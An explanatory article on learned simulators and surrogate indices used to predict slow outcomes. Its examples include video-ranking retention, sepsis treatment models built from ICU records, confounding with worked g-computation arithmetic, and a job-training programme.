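# Learned simulators as substitutes for slow real-world outcomes

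## Why outcomes are slow and what a simulator replaces

A learned simulator is a model, fitted to data, that predicts the results of actions and that people can run repeatedly in place of the real system. Its main advantage is speed. Many decisions show their results only after months or years, and a simulator that predicts them in seconds lets people compare many options, or train an automatic decision rule, before the first real result arrives. The idea has roots in control engineering and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

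Suppose an online service changes its ranking algorithm, the program that decides which posts or videos each user sees first. The company wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users six months from now, but it has only about seven days of data on clicks, likes, comments and return visits. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) treat this as the standard problem in their field. Typical experiments last between three days and three months. Some companies occasionally run a test for longer, but a large platform starts ten thousand or more experiments a year and cannot delay every decision by six months.

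Delay is only one reason to simulate. Real trials can also be dangerous or expensive. When a cancer treatment is judged by survival, more money can't shorten the wait, because the period over which survival is measured has to pass. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the same point about new drugs, which need real-world trials however much AI speeds up their design. Testing the cancer treatment is also dangerous, since a bad rule for choosing doses harms the patients on whom a doctor tries it. When a robot learns to pick up a cup, each attempt produces a result within minutes, so delay hardly matters. But learning by trial and error takes a great many attempts, which is expensive because each one occupies a machine and usually a person.

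These reasons often occur together (healthcare has all of them), but they have different consequences for anyone who relies on a simulator. An engineer who doubts a prediction about the robot can test it the same afternoon, whereas checking a prediction about five-year survival takes five years.

### The ranking problem in the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has terms for stating exactly what a simulator has to predict. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard definitions. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) applies them to the ranking system of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, which provides a worked example of the opening case.

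The *state* is the information the system has when it must act. At Kuaishou it includes the user's age, gender and location, the user's reactions over the previous three requests for videos, and the features of the videos available to show. The *action* is what the system then does. At Kuaishou it is a list of eight numbers between 0 and 4. Eight existing models predict how the user will respond to each candidate video (watch time, likes, follows, comments and so on), and each number in the action is the weight given to one of these predictions. A video's ranking score is the weighted sum of its predictions, and the system shows the user the six videos with the highest scores.

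A *reward* is a number that measures how well a step turned out. Kuaishou uses an immediate reward, which adds up watch time and interactions such as likes and comments, and a delayed one, which is the time until the user next opens the app. The system aims to make that time as short as possible. A *policy* is the rule that chooses an action based on the state. In Kuaishou's case, the state is the data it holds about a user, and the action is a set of eight weights.

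After each action, the state changes as the user watches or scrolls past, stays or leaves, or comes back tomorrow or next week. Levine and colleagues write this step as $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. In a live service, the step depends on real people, who respond at their own pace. A simulator replaces this step, and usually the reward as well.

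The *value* of a policy is the total reward that it can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ the reward and $H$ the *horizon*, meaning the number of steps over which consequences count. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Together, the horizon and discount factor determine what "long-term" means. Kuaishou's discount factor is 0.95 from one visit to the next, and Cai and colleagues report that it outperformed the other values they tried. They apply no discount within a visit, because the return time arrives only at the end and would otherwise be discounted to almost nothing. At 0.95 per visit, a visit fourteen visits ahead has about half the weight of the present one. For someone who opens the app once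 a day, a visit six months ahead has roughly one ten-thousandth. A policy can therefore score very well even though its effect at six months contributes almost nothing to the score. A company that cares about month six has to choose a discount factor closer to 1 or measure month six separately.

The service also has *logged data*, which records past situations, the actions the old ranking took in them, and what followed. *Offline reinforcement learning* means learning a policy from such data alone, with no contact with the real system until training has finished. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the term only for this strict case, because the older name "batch reinforcement learning" sometimes covers methods that collect new data between rounds.

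Logged data only record how people reacted to the videos that the old ranking showed them. If the new ranking had shown something else in the third minute, the user might have left in the fourth, but the logs have no record of that. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which proposes simulated users for testing recommender systems, argues that replaying logs takes few resources but misses the interactions that a new policy would cause. One remedy is to estimate the value of actions directly from the logs, without a simulator. Another is to fit a simulator to the logs and train the new policy in it.

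For their offline experiments, Cai and colleagues built a simulator from a public set of short-video logs. Its three parts predict the user's immediate reactions, whether the user leaves, and the chance that the user comes back on each of the next ten days. The policy picks its weights, the simulator returns a reaction, the state changes, and the loop repeats. One such simulated sequence is called a *rollout*. A rollout takes only as long as its computation, whereas in the live test that followed, the policy's advantage in how often people opened the app took about 100 days to level off. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) uses a similar simulator, with user dropout built in, and cites the cost of collecting live feedback as the reason.

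### Hand-written simulators, learned simulators, world models and digital twins

A hand-written simulator contains rules that its programmers already knew. A chess program includes the rules of chess, and a physics engine includes equations of motion. Reinforcement learning had its most famous successes in settings like these, such as Go and StarCraft II, where the rules are exact and the reward is clear. Robotics researchers also build detailed simulators by hand, train policies in them and transfer the policies to real machines. Levine and colleagues call this approach pragmatic and often effective, but they see its popularity as a sign that learning from existing records does not work well enough to replace much of this manual work.

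We have no equations that predict whether a person will open an app on a given day. A learned simulator is useful here because it learns the relation between action and consequence from data, but its predictions are supported only in situations the data cover.

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in model-based reinforcement learning, a "world model" is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a learned predictor of reward. Kuaishou's simulator fits that definition, though Cai and colleagues just call it a simulator. Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early version, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018, he and David Ha showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations generated by such a model. People have since extended the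 term to large video generators, though whether those qualify is disputed.

*World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model's predicted future to change with the robot's action, in a way that helps someone decide what the robot should do. Producing convincing video of a robot arm is not enough on its own. The same test applies to the ranking case. A model might forecast next month's daily users very well from the season and the recent trend, yet be useless for choosing a ranking because its forecast is the same whichever ranking the company picks.

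A digital twin is a simulator linked to one particular system. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) requires the model to mirror that system, take in new data from it over time, predict, and inform decisions, with information flowing both ways between the virtual and the physical. For example, a model of an aircraft engine would qualify if it received sensor readings after every flight and was then used to set the engine's maintenance schedule. The model can consist of physical equations, statistics learned from data, or both, so a digital twin can be hand-written, learned, or a mix of the two.

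People use the term "digital twin" loosely. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 health studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin, and only 18 met the National Academies' definition. The largest group, 56 studies, consisted of models personalised to a patient that took in no further data and supported no decision. Another 15 described cohorts of virtual patients who did not correspond to particular people. Only one study had a twin that acted on its patient automatically, through a defibrillator. *Digital Twins in Orthopedics and Trauma* describes the same loose usage in bone and joint surgery and warns that clinicians may lose confidence when the promised benefits fail to appear. Most of these models are matched to one particular patient, machine or site, and that looser definition is the workable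 one. It doesn't require a twin to update, so it is worth checking whether each one does.

### Three uses, three standards of accuracy

A simulator has to be "fit for purpose", according to the National Academies. In the ranking case there are at least three purposes, with quite different requirements.

Suppose the company has two finished rankings and wants the better one. In six months, it would have 50.0 million daily users under the old ranking and 50.5 million under the new one. A simulator that predicts 46.0 and 46.4 million is badly wrong about both but still leads to the right choice, because its errors are nearly the same and cancel in the comparison. Industry practice relies on this. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together mostly judged early measurements by whether they led to the same decision as the long-term result, and the paper notes that this may be a lower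 bar than an accurate estimate. The errors cancel only if both predictions share them. If the simulator misjudges the very thing that the new ranking changes, such as the appeal of sensational videos, the comparison fails too.

Forecasting a single outcome does not have this advantage. If the company wants to know how many servers to buy, 46.4 million is the wrong number. A patient who asks about the odds of surviving five years on a given drug likewise needs the actual odds. A forecast's value must be accurate, and it should come with a range that reflects its uncertainty. But a forecast concerns only one policy, often one already in use, for which records are plentiful.

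Training a policy requires the simulator to be accurate across a much wider range of cases. Kuaishou's eight weights can take endless combinations, most of which no user has ever experienced, and training moves toward whichever ones the simulator scores highest. The simulator's accuracy under the old ranking is weak evidence of its accuracy on those combinations. It has to be right, or at least not wildly optimistic, about any combination the search reaches.

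It is easy to move from training in a simulator to evaluating in it without noticing that these are different uses. In their offline experiments, Cai and colleagues trained several algorithms in their simulator and then compared them in the same simulator. Their own method achieved an average time to return of 1.89 days, compared with 2.04 for an older search method. This shows that the new method is better at optimising outcomes in the simulator. They used the live test to find out whether it is also better for users.

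### Learning from experience that arrives late

Ranking systems and hospitals had these problems long before anyone proposed building general AI systems that learn from outcomes. David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in their essay that AI systems are running out of useful human-written data and should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. Silver was the lead author of the paper on AlphaGo, the program that beat top human Go players, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

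Today a system's reward often comes from a human rater who judges its answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton object that a system trained this way cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the world itself. A health assistant would learn from resting heart rate and sleep, a language tutor from exam results, and a scientific agent from measured carbon dioxide levels. They also want such systems to pursue goals over months or years, accepting steps that bring no benefit, or even some harm, in the short term.

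The argument against prejudgement seems sound as far as it goes, but prejudgement has the large advantage of being immediate. The rater can score a lesson plan today, but the exam isn't until June. Many of the signals on Silver and Sutton's list also arrive late, and the ones that matter most tend to be the latest. A learned simulator is meant to answer as quickly as the rater while basing its answer on recorded consequences. The essay gives this role to a world model, which would predict how a user's heart rate or sleep might change after a recommendation to join a gym. The assistant would plan with those predictions, and continued contact with the user would correct the model's errors.

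That last step takes as long as the real outcome takes to arrive. A model of tonight's sleep can be corrected tomorrow morning, while each correction to a model of five-year survival takes five years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge this constraint in general terms and suggest it may be a safety benefit, because it could limit how fast AI improves itself. They also concede that earlier agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems to open-ended ones. Their essay proposes a research direction and reports no experiments of its own, and they leave open how accurate the world model would have to be until the real outcome arrives.

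A policy trained in a simulator can score well by exploiting the simulator's errors. The evidence that would expose those errors is the real outcome that the simulator replaces, which has not happened yet.

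## How a simulator is learned from records of past decisions

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors in intensive care treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and they adjust both over hours and days. Large amounts of fluid restore blood pressure but can later damage the lungs or kidneys. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a learned simulator of these patients and trained a treatment policy in it. Their simulator is small, so it is a good example for following the construction from start to finish.

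### Four steps from the records to a running simulator

The builder first turns the records into entries, each holding a state, an action, the next state and a reward. Wu and colleagues took 20,092 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records, and divided each stay into four-hour steps. The state is a list of 42 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and earlier treatment. The action is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five dose levels for each. For example, an entry might record a patient's values at noon, a medium dose of fluid with no vasopressor, and the patient's values at four o'clock. The reward rises when a standard organ-failure score or the blood lactate level improves. It also includes a penalty for breaking treatment guidelines and a final term for survival or death.

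Mistakes in preparing the records can spoil everything that follows. *Medical world models in healthcare*, a review by Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), describes several. If a hospital settles on a diagnosis at the end of a stay and the builder dates it to admission, the model learns from information that no doctor had at the time. In one study, this error substantially inflated measured performance, and the model was less accurate when histories were limited to what was known at the time. Blank entries also carry information, because doctors order tests when they suspect trouble. For 86% of 272 common laboratory tests at two hospitals, the mere presence of an order was associated with survival.

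The next step is to fit a probability model of the next state. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the next states in the records are as probable as possible:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

Here $s_i$, $a_i$ and $s'_i$ are the state, action and next state in entry $i$, and $N$ is the number of entries. Wu and colleagues use a neural network that first summarises the patient's history, then takes a proposed dose and returns a normal distribution for the next state, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. For a single variable, maximising the likelihood of such a model amounts to minimising this penalty, summed over all entries:

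$$\frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma$$

Suppose the model predicts a blood pressure of 65 and the record shows 72. The penalty is about 6.8 if the predicted spread was 2, 2.4 if it was 7, and 3.1 if it was 20. Fitting therefore discourages spreads that are too narrow or too wide for the size of the model's errors.

A simulator also needs a predictor of the reward or final outcome. In the sepsis simulator, this predictor estimates the clinical outcome from a sequence of states and doses. Given one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, it assigns the higher risk to the first about 80% of the time (an "area under the curve", or AUC, of 0.804, where 0.5 is guessing). The average error of the predicted states was 0.316, but this figure is of little use to a clinician because it pools many different variables.

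Finally, the builder runs the two models in a loop, starting from a real patient's state. The policy picks a dose, the first model predicts the state four hours later, and that prediction becomes the input for the next dose. The outcome predictor scores the resulting sequence. Wu and colleagues pass on only the mean of the predicted distribution at each step, which is simple but discards the spread, so if a dose stabilises some patients and overloads others with fluid, the mean describes neither group.

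The policy is a small language model that generates several possible doses, uses the simulator to predict the likely response to each, and then chooses a dose. It learned partly by imitating recorded treatment decisions and partly by trial and error in the simulator.

### Ensembles, video models and sequences of medical events

The sepsis simulator is a single small network, and Wu and colleagues found no significant gain from making it larger or more complex. A common extension is an *ensemble*, in which the builder fits several small networks to the same records from different random starting points. The networks' predictions agree where the records hold many similar entries and scatter where there are too few to constrain them, so the scatter gives a rough measure of the simulator's uncertainty. Ensembles take little compute and suit states that can be described by a short list of numbers,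 but someone has to choose those numbers beforehand.

A video model avoids that choice because its state is the image. SAW, one of the surgical models in Fan and colleagues' review, generates video of keyhole surgery from earlier frames and the path of the instrument's tip. It is a diffusion model, trained to recover real frames from copies with added noise. The instrument's path is the action, and without it the model could only continue the video. Training therefore requires video paired with records of the instrument's movement, and such data are scarce. One consortium gathered them from more than 50 institutions. Other groups infer the actions from changes between frames, which risks confusing a moving instrument with a moving camera.

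Video models can produce footage that looks convincing but gets important details wrong. Four surgeons rated operations generated by a leading video model that had no special surgical training. They found that the footage looked highly plausible but contained critical failures in how the instruments worked and how the tissue responded.

A *sequence model* of medical events treats a patient's record as a string of diagnoses, tests and prescriptions, and predicts the next event from all the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. It is again fitted by maximum likelihood. Delphi-2M, which was trained on data from 400,000 participants in the UK Biobank health study, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers tested it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any parameters. It can generate a health history of up to 20 years by sampling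 one event after another.

Such models are well suited to forecasting but awkward for choosing treatments. As Fan and colleagues note, most of them treat a prescription as one more event in the stream. The model then predicts both what doctors will do and how the disease will progress, and the two are hard to separate. The sequence model in *EHRWorld* (Mu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates them more cleanly. The user supplies the orders at each step, and the model predicts the results of any tests ordered. It adds any drugs and procedures ordered to the history on which later predictions depend.

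Ensembles, video models and sequence models all learn what tended to follow an action in the records, which can be very different from what would follow if someone else chose the action.

### A drug that looks harmful in the records

Take 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill. A drug cuts deaths from 50% to 40% among the severe cases and from 20% to 10% among the mild ones, so it helps everyone equally. Doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The hospital's records then look like this:

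| | Treated patients | Deaths among treated | Untreated patients | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mild | 100 | 10 (10%) | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 500 | 130 (26%) |

The rows for each severity level show that the drug reduces deaths. The bottom row shows the opposite because most of the treated patients were severely ill to begin with. This is called *confounding*. Severity influences both the doctor's choice and the outcome, so deaths caused by the illness appear to be caused by the drug. Treating everyone would result in 250 deaths (25%), compared with 350 (35%) if no one were treated.

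If the simulator has no column for severity, fitting it by maximum likelihood gives a 34% risk of death with the drug and 26% without. Those forecasts are correct, and they will hold for the hospital's next thousand patients as long as the doctors keep treating the same kinds of people. But a policy trained in this simulator will learn to treat no one, with a predicted death rate of 26%. The real death rate would be 35%, compared with 30% under the doctors' current decisions.

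### Repairing the estimate with g-computation

If the records include severity, the repair is simple. The builder fits the risk of death for each combination of severity and treatment, then averages those risks over the severity of all 1,000 patients. This is *g-computation*. For a treatment $a$ and severity $l$, it gives

$$P(\text{death if everyone receives } a) = \sum_{l} P(\text{death} \mid l, a)\, P(l)$$

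With the drug, the sum is $0.5 \times 0.40 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.25$. Without it, the sum is $0.5 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.35$. Both are the true values. The misleading 34% uses the same risks and is wrong only because it weights them by $P(l \mid a)$, the mix of severity among the patients whom doctors chose to treat, instead of $P(l)$, the mix among all patients. Those weights give $0.8 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.34$.

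When treatment lasts several days, today's dose changes tomorrow's blood pressure, which affects both tomorrow's dose and survival. The statistician James Robins extended the formula to such sequences. In his version, the analyst predicts the patient's condition at each step from the history so far, applies the treatment under study instead of what the doctor would have done, and continues until the outcome. This is the same procedure as a rollout. Fan and colleagues point out that a world model computes Robins's formula by random sampling when it repeatedly draws the next state under a chosen series of actions.

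The equivalence requires three conditions. The treatment must be well defined, so that "a medium dose" means the same thing in the simulator as in the records (*consistency*). Among patients with the same recorded history, those who received the treatment must not have differed in prognosis before treatment from those who did not (*exchangeability*). The records must also include patients with each relevant history who received each treatment in question (*positivity*). If doctors had treated every severe case, the records would contain no untreated severe patients, but a neural network would still predict an outcome for them. The equivalence also requires the model to fit the data well wherever the rollout goes. When these conditions fail, according to Fan and colleagues, the rollout reproduces past treatment habits instead of the effects of treatment.

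One model in their review, CaMeWM, has the conditions built in. It simulates liver tumours after a procedure that delivers chemotherapy and blocks the tumour's blood supply. It accepts a question about a treatment only if comparable patients in the records received that treatment. This restriction addresses positivity, which anyone can check by counting those patients. Exchangeability is harder to check because it concerns what the records leave out.

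### Why the fit gives no warning

If the doctors in the example judged severity at the bedside and never wrote it down, the records would hold only the bottom row of the table. Imagine a second hospital where all patients are alike, doctors choose whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the drug actually raises the death rate from 26% to 34%. The two hospitals would have the same records, even though everyone should receive the drug in the first hospital and no one should in the second.

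No statistic computed from those records can distinguish the two hospitals. Any model has the same likelihood in both and the same accuracy on held-out patients. Records from a million more patients would only make the 34% and 26% estimates more precise. An ensemble doesn't help either, because all its models would converge on the same two figures and their agreement would look like confidence. Researchers can sometimes bound the effect of a hidden factor by adding assumptions that do not come from fitting the model.

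Knowledge from outside the records can reveal the problem. If trials have established that a drug raises blood pressure, a simulator in which it lowers blood pressure is wrong, even if it forecasts well. Fan and colleagues describe a study that applied this kind of check to forecasting models on eight datasets with real actions. For five of the datasets, the researchers could say beforehand which way an action should move the forecast. On four of those five, the model settings with the lowest forecasting error got the direction right no more often than chance. Training the models on the known directions improved their response to actions without changing their forecasting error, so that error had not been a guide to the fault.

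A model of a health-advertising campaign, fitted to 147,173 patients, is an example. The simulator's predicted rate of "conversion", the response the campaign was meant to produce, was 0.31. When its developers switched off all future advertising in the simulation, the rate rose to 0.89. They attributed the rise to selection in who had seen the advertisements, much as in the drug example, rather than to advertising putting patients off. The result was absurd enough to reveal the problem, but a rise from 0.31 to 0.35 would have been easy to believe.

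A simulator can get the average risks with and without a drug right and still not show how many patients the drug harms. In the severe group, the drug cuts deaths from 50 to 40 in every hundred. It might save ten patients and harm none, or save thirty and kill twenty others. The records fit both possibilities because they show each patient's outcome either with the drug or without it, never both. Fan and colleagues cite a formal analysis which found that patient simulators can predict all the same risks and still imply different numbers of people harmed by a change of treatment.

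### What the medical world models have shown

Medical researchers have built many learned simulators in a short time. Fan and colleagues searched four databases in July 2026 and screened 1,455 records, but only 14 met their strict definition of a medical world model study. More than half of these were available as preprints. Another review, *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses the general definition of a world model and sorts the work by what it contributes to a simulator: a representation of the patient, a model of change over time, or support for choosing a treatment.

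Liu and colleagues consider a model clinically meaningful once people can compare its rollouts to guide a decision. Before trusting that comparison, Fan and colleagues want a precisely stated treatment question, a check that comparable patients received each option, tests of how much a hidden factor could change the answer, and agreement with randomised trials. Their standard is more useful to anyone who plans to act on a simulator, and the best-known recent models do not meet it.

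EHRWorld has the broadest coverage of hospital care. Mu and colleagues trained it on most of 110,513 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, containing about 17.5 million events, and held back 579 stays for testing. In the test, each model was given the doctors' real orders and predicted the results from admission to discharge. The largest version of EHRWorld scored 0.765 on a combined measure of accuracy, against 0.618 for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose language model not trained on these records. Most of that gap comes from one of the measure's three components, the prediction of categories such as microbiology results, where EHRWorld scored 0.913 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.553. The gap was much smaller for numerical values such as blood tests, at 0.716 against 0.674.

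EHRWorld also has a timing problem of the kind that Fan and colleagues warn about. It receives the patient's diagnoses at every step, including the first, but Mu and colleagues took those diagnoses from discharge summaries, which doctors write when the stay is over. A simulator for newly admitted patients would not have those diagnoses, so the published score may be too favourable for that use. Mu and colleagues describe the training as "causal", but the procedure they describe ensures that predictions draw on earlier events and does not adjust for how doctors chose the treatments. They acknowledge that they tested forecasting and did not assess treatment choice or decision support.

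*PatientWM* (Kan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit about its limits. The model compresses laboratory results, clinical events and monitor signals into one internal state and predicts how that state changes over six-hour steps. One of its two main datasets is MIMIC-III, an older version of the same database, which supplied 53,329 intensive-care stays and 857,835 steps from one state to the next. Across seven outcomes in MIMIC-III, including kidney injury and death within 24 hours, the model's average AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.619 for the best rival. On a different set of outcomes in MIMIC-IV, its lead was much smaller, at 0.799 to 0.797.

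When Kan and colleagues removed the treatments from the model's input, the AUC on the seven MIMIC-III outcomes fell from 0.797 to 0.607. They take this as support for including actions in the model. The drop does support including them for forecasting, but it is little evidence that the model has learned what the treatments do. In the drug example, knowing who received the drug also improves the forecast, because it indicates who was severely ill, but the drug's apparent effect is still the opposite of its real one.

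Kan and colleagues also evaluate "action planning". The model predicts the consequences of several candidate treatments and ranks them, and the score is how often it ranks the doctor's recorded choice first. PatientWM did so in 75% of the cases where that choice was among the candidates. But a simulator that correctly ranked a better treatment above the doctor's would score lower on this test. The paper states that the model's target is the observed clinical process, "not an interventional treatment-response law", and its ethics statement disclaims any estimate of causal effects.

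Wu and colleagues went furthest by training a policy in their simulator and trying to measure its value. They used *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from recorded episodes how a new policy would have performed. A typical method gives extra weight to episodes in which doctors did what the policy recommends. On 725 recorded episodes, one such estimate of the policy's value was 10.01, compared with 5.06 for the doctors. The policy also recommended extreme underdoses or overdoses slightly less often than the doctors gave them.

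Those estimates, like the simulator, depend on the recorded variables capturing the reasons for the doctors' choices. If severity is left out of the drug example, the weighting method estimates a 26% death rate for the policy of treating no one, the same wrong answer the simulator gives. The estimates can also contradict each other. When Wu and colleagues gave the simulator to Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose language model, without further training, one estimate of the value of the model's policy fell from 8.17 to 4.05 while another rose from 9.09 to 10.01. They conclude that language models misuse the simulator without further training, which may be right. But when two estimates disagree about whether a policy got better or worse, a high value on either is weak evidence that patients would do better.

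None of these three projects tested a policy on patients. The other treatment models that Fan and colleagues tabulate were also evaluated only on past records or in simulation. MeWM, a 2025 model of liver tumours, used 338 pairs of scans taken before and after treatment at one centre, plus 78 outside cases. Its agreement with the recorded treatments may only show that it has learned local practice. The evidence for HealthFormer, a model of physiological measurements, is somewhat better because its developers compared its predictions with individual changes over six months in a nutrition trial that they had kept out of training.

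World models have guided ultrasound scans of living people. In a small feasibility study, operators followed a world model's instructions for moving the probe to obtain a particular view of the carotid artery, and 83% of attempts on volunteers new to the model succeeded. The operator can see within seconds whether each probe movement has worked.

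## Predicting a delayed outcome from early signals

A company that wants to know the six-month effect of a new ranking can measure how real users react in the first week and predict only what happens after that, instead of simulating all six months. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a *surrogate*. Medical researchers, for example, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival.

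One surrogate rarely captures everything a treatment does. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the long-term outcome, and many technology companies now use their method. The method is simpler than a learned simulator because it predicts the final outcome directly from the early signals, without modeling the states in between.

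### How the surrogate index works

The method needs two datasets. The first comes from a short experiment in which the company randomly assigns users to the old or the new ranking and records their early signals, such as sessions in the first week, but not the long-term outcome. The second consists of older records with the same early signals and the long-term outcome. These records do not need to show which treatment anyone received.

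From the older records, the analyst fits the expected long-term outcome $Y$ for a person with early signals $s$ and background $x$, where background means anything known before the treatment, such as age or past activity:

$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x,\ \text{older records}\,]$$

This prediction is the *surrogate index*. The analyst computes it for everyone in the experiment and subtracts the average in the control arm from the average in the treated arm. If the experiment is randomised and the fitted relation is a straight line that uses only the early signals, the estimate is

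$$\hat{\tau} = \gamma\,(\bar{S}_1 - \bar{S}_0)$$

where $\bar{S}_1$ and $\bar{S}_0$ are the average signals in the two arms and $\gamma$ is the slope in the older records. Suppose the new ranking raises weekly sessions from 5.0 to 5.2, and each extra session in the older records goes with 2 percentage points more retention, the share of users still active after six months. The index predicts a gain of $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ points.

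That prediction is right under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*: the experiment is properly randomised, or the recorded background accounts for any difference between the arms.
- *Surrogacy*: the early signals carry the whole effect. Two users with the same signals and background have the same expected retention, whichever ranking they saw.
- *Comparability*: the relation between early signals and the outcome is the same in the older records and the new experiment.

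The company can guarantee the first assumption by running the experiment well. It cannot test the other two with these data, because they include nobody whose treatment and long-term outcome are both known. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two datasets could contradict the assumptions.

An early signal can mispredict a delayed outcome when the relationship between them changes. In online advertising, if most past advertisements were informative, clicks predict purchases because the people who clicked were usually interested in the product. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people with no interest, so an index based on clicks overstates its sales. Adding a second signal, such as time spent on the seller's site, should reduce the error. Using more signals generally makes it more plausible that they capture the advertisement's full effect on sales (an assumption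 called surrogacy), but does not guarantee it.

### How sessions can rise while retention falls

People with plenty of free time open an app more often and are also more likely to keep their subscription. Free time therefore confounds the early signal and the outcome too, a situation that Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) call "exceedingly commonplace" in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*. Randomising the ranking doesn't remove this confounding, because users still decide how many sessions they have. If half of the 2-point link comes from free time, an extra session raises retention by only 1 point, and the true gain is 0.2 points.

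Now suppose the new ranking gets its extra sessions by promoting sensational videos, and users gradually lose trust in the service. The loss of trust does not show up in first-week sessions, but by month six it has lowered retention by 0.5 points, so the true effect is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$ points. The company sees more sessions, knows that sessions correlate with retention, and launches a change that drives users away. This is the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes but makes the outcome itself worse.

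Free time and lost trust both break the surrogacy assumption. Compare two users who each had five sessions, one under each ranking. The user with the new ranking had some help in reaching five, and so probably has a little less free time, which accounts for 0.2 points less expected retention. Lost trust accounts for another 0.5. Surrogacy requires the two users to have equal prospects, but here they differ by 0.7 points. Leaving out background variables, the formula that Athey and colleagues derive for the resulting error is

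$$\tau - \hat{\tau} = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, \text{treated}] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, \text{control}]\big)\,\frac{\rho(S)\,(1-\rho(S))}{\rho\,(1-\rho)}\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the true effect, $\rho$ is the share of users in the treated arm, and $\rho(S)$ is the probability that a user with signals $S$ is in that arm. The first factor is the gap in outcomes between treated and untreated users with the same signals. The fraction is near 0 if the signals identify a user's arm and near 1 if they barely do. A shift from 5.0 to 5.2 sessions barely distinguishes the arms, so almost the whole gap of 0.7 becomes error and turns +0.4 into −0.3.

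The short experiment cannot measure that gap, so the analyst must assume a limit on it. If the gap is at most 0.3 points in either direction, the true effect lies between about +0.1 and +0.7, and launching looks safe. If the gap could be as large as 0.7 points, the range widens to between −0.3 and +1.1. Athey and colleagues show that if the analyst assumes no limit and the outcome has no natural maximum, as with earnings, the data are consistent with an effect of any size.

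The paradox can also occur when a change affects retention only through sessions. Bibaut and colleagues describe a change that strongly raises engagement among users who would have stayed anyway and slightly lowers it among those close to leaving. Suppose the first group is 80% of users and gains 0.3 sessions each, with no effect on retention. The other 20% lose 0.2 sessions each, and each lost session lowers their retention by 10 points. Average sessions rise by 0.2, as before, and the index still predicts a 0.4-point rise in retention, but retention falls by 0.4 points. An analyst whose records identified the two groups could avoid the error by fitting the index separately for each.

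### A job-training programme followed for nine years

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and tried to predict them from the early ones. Their older records came from 13,725 people at three other sites, with the treatment removed from the data.

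The table compares the index with the assumption that the average effect so far will last. All figures are percentage points of employment, and the correct answer is 6.4.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the nine-year result. The average effect over those six quarters was nearly twice that result because the programme's benefit faded. Earnings followed the same pattern, with a true gain of \$249 a quarter, an index estimate of \$239 and a six-quarter average of \$327.

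This is good evidence that the method can work, but the test was somewhat favourable. The long-term outcome is an average over 36 quarters, and the index already includes the first six. The researchers also knew the nine-year result when they concluded that six quarters were enough. An analyst who stopped after one quarter would have reported 1.1 points with a standard error of 0.3, which is precise but far too low. Athey and colleagues propose building a library of indices checked against long-term results, so that a six-quarter index that worked for several job-training programmes could be used for the next one.

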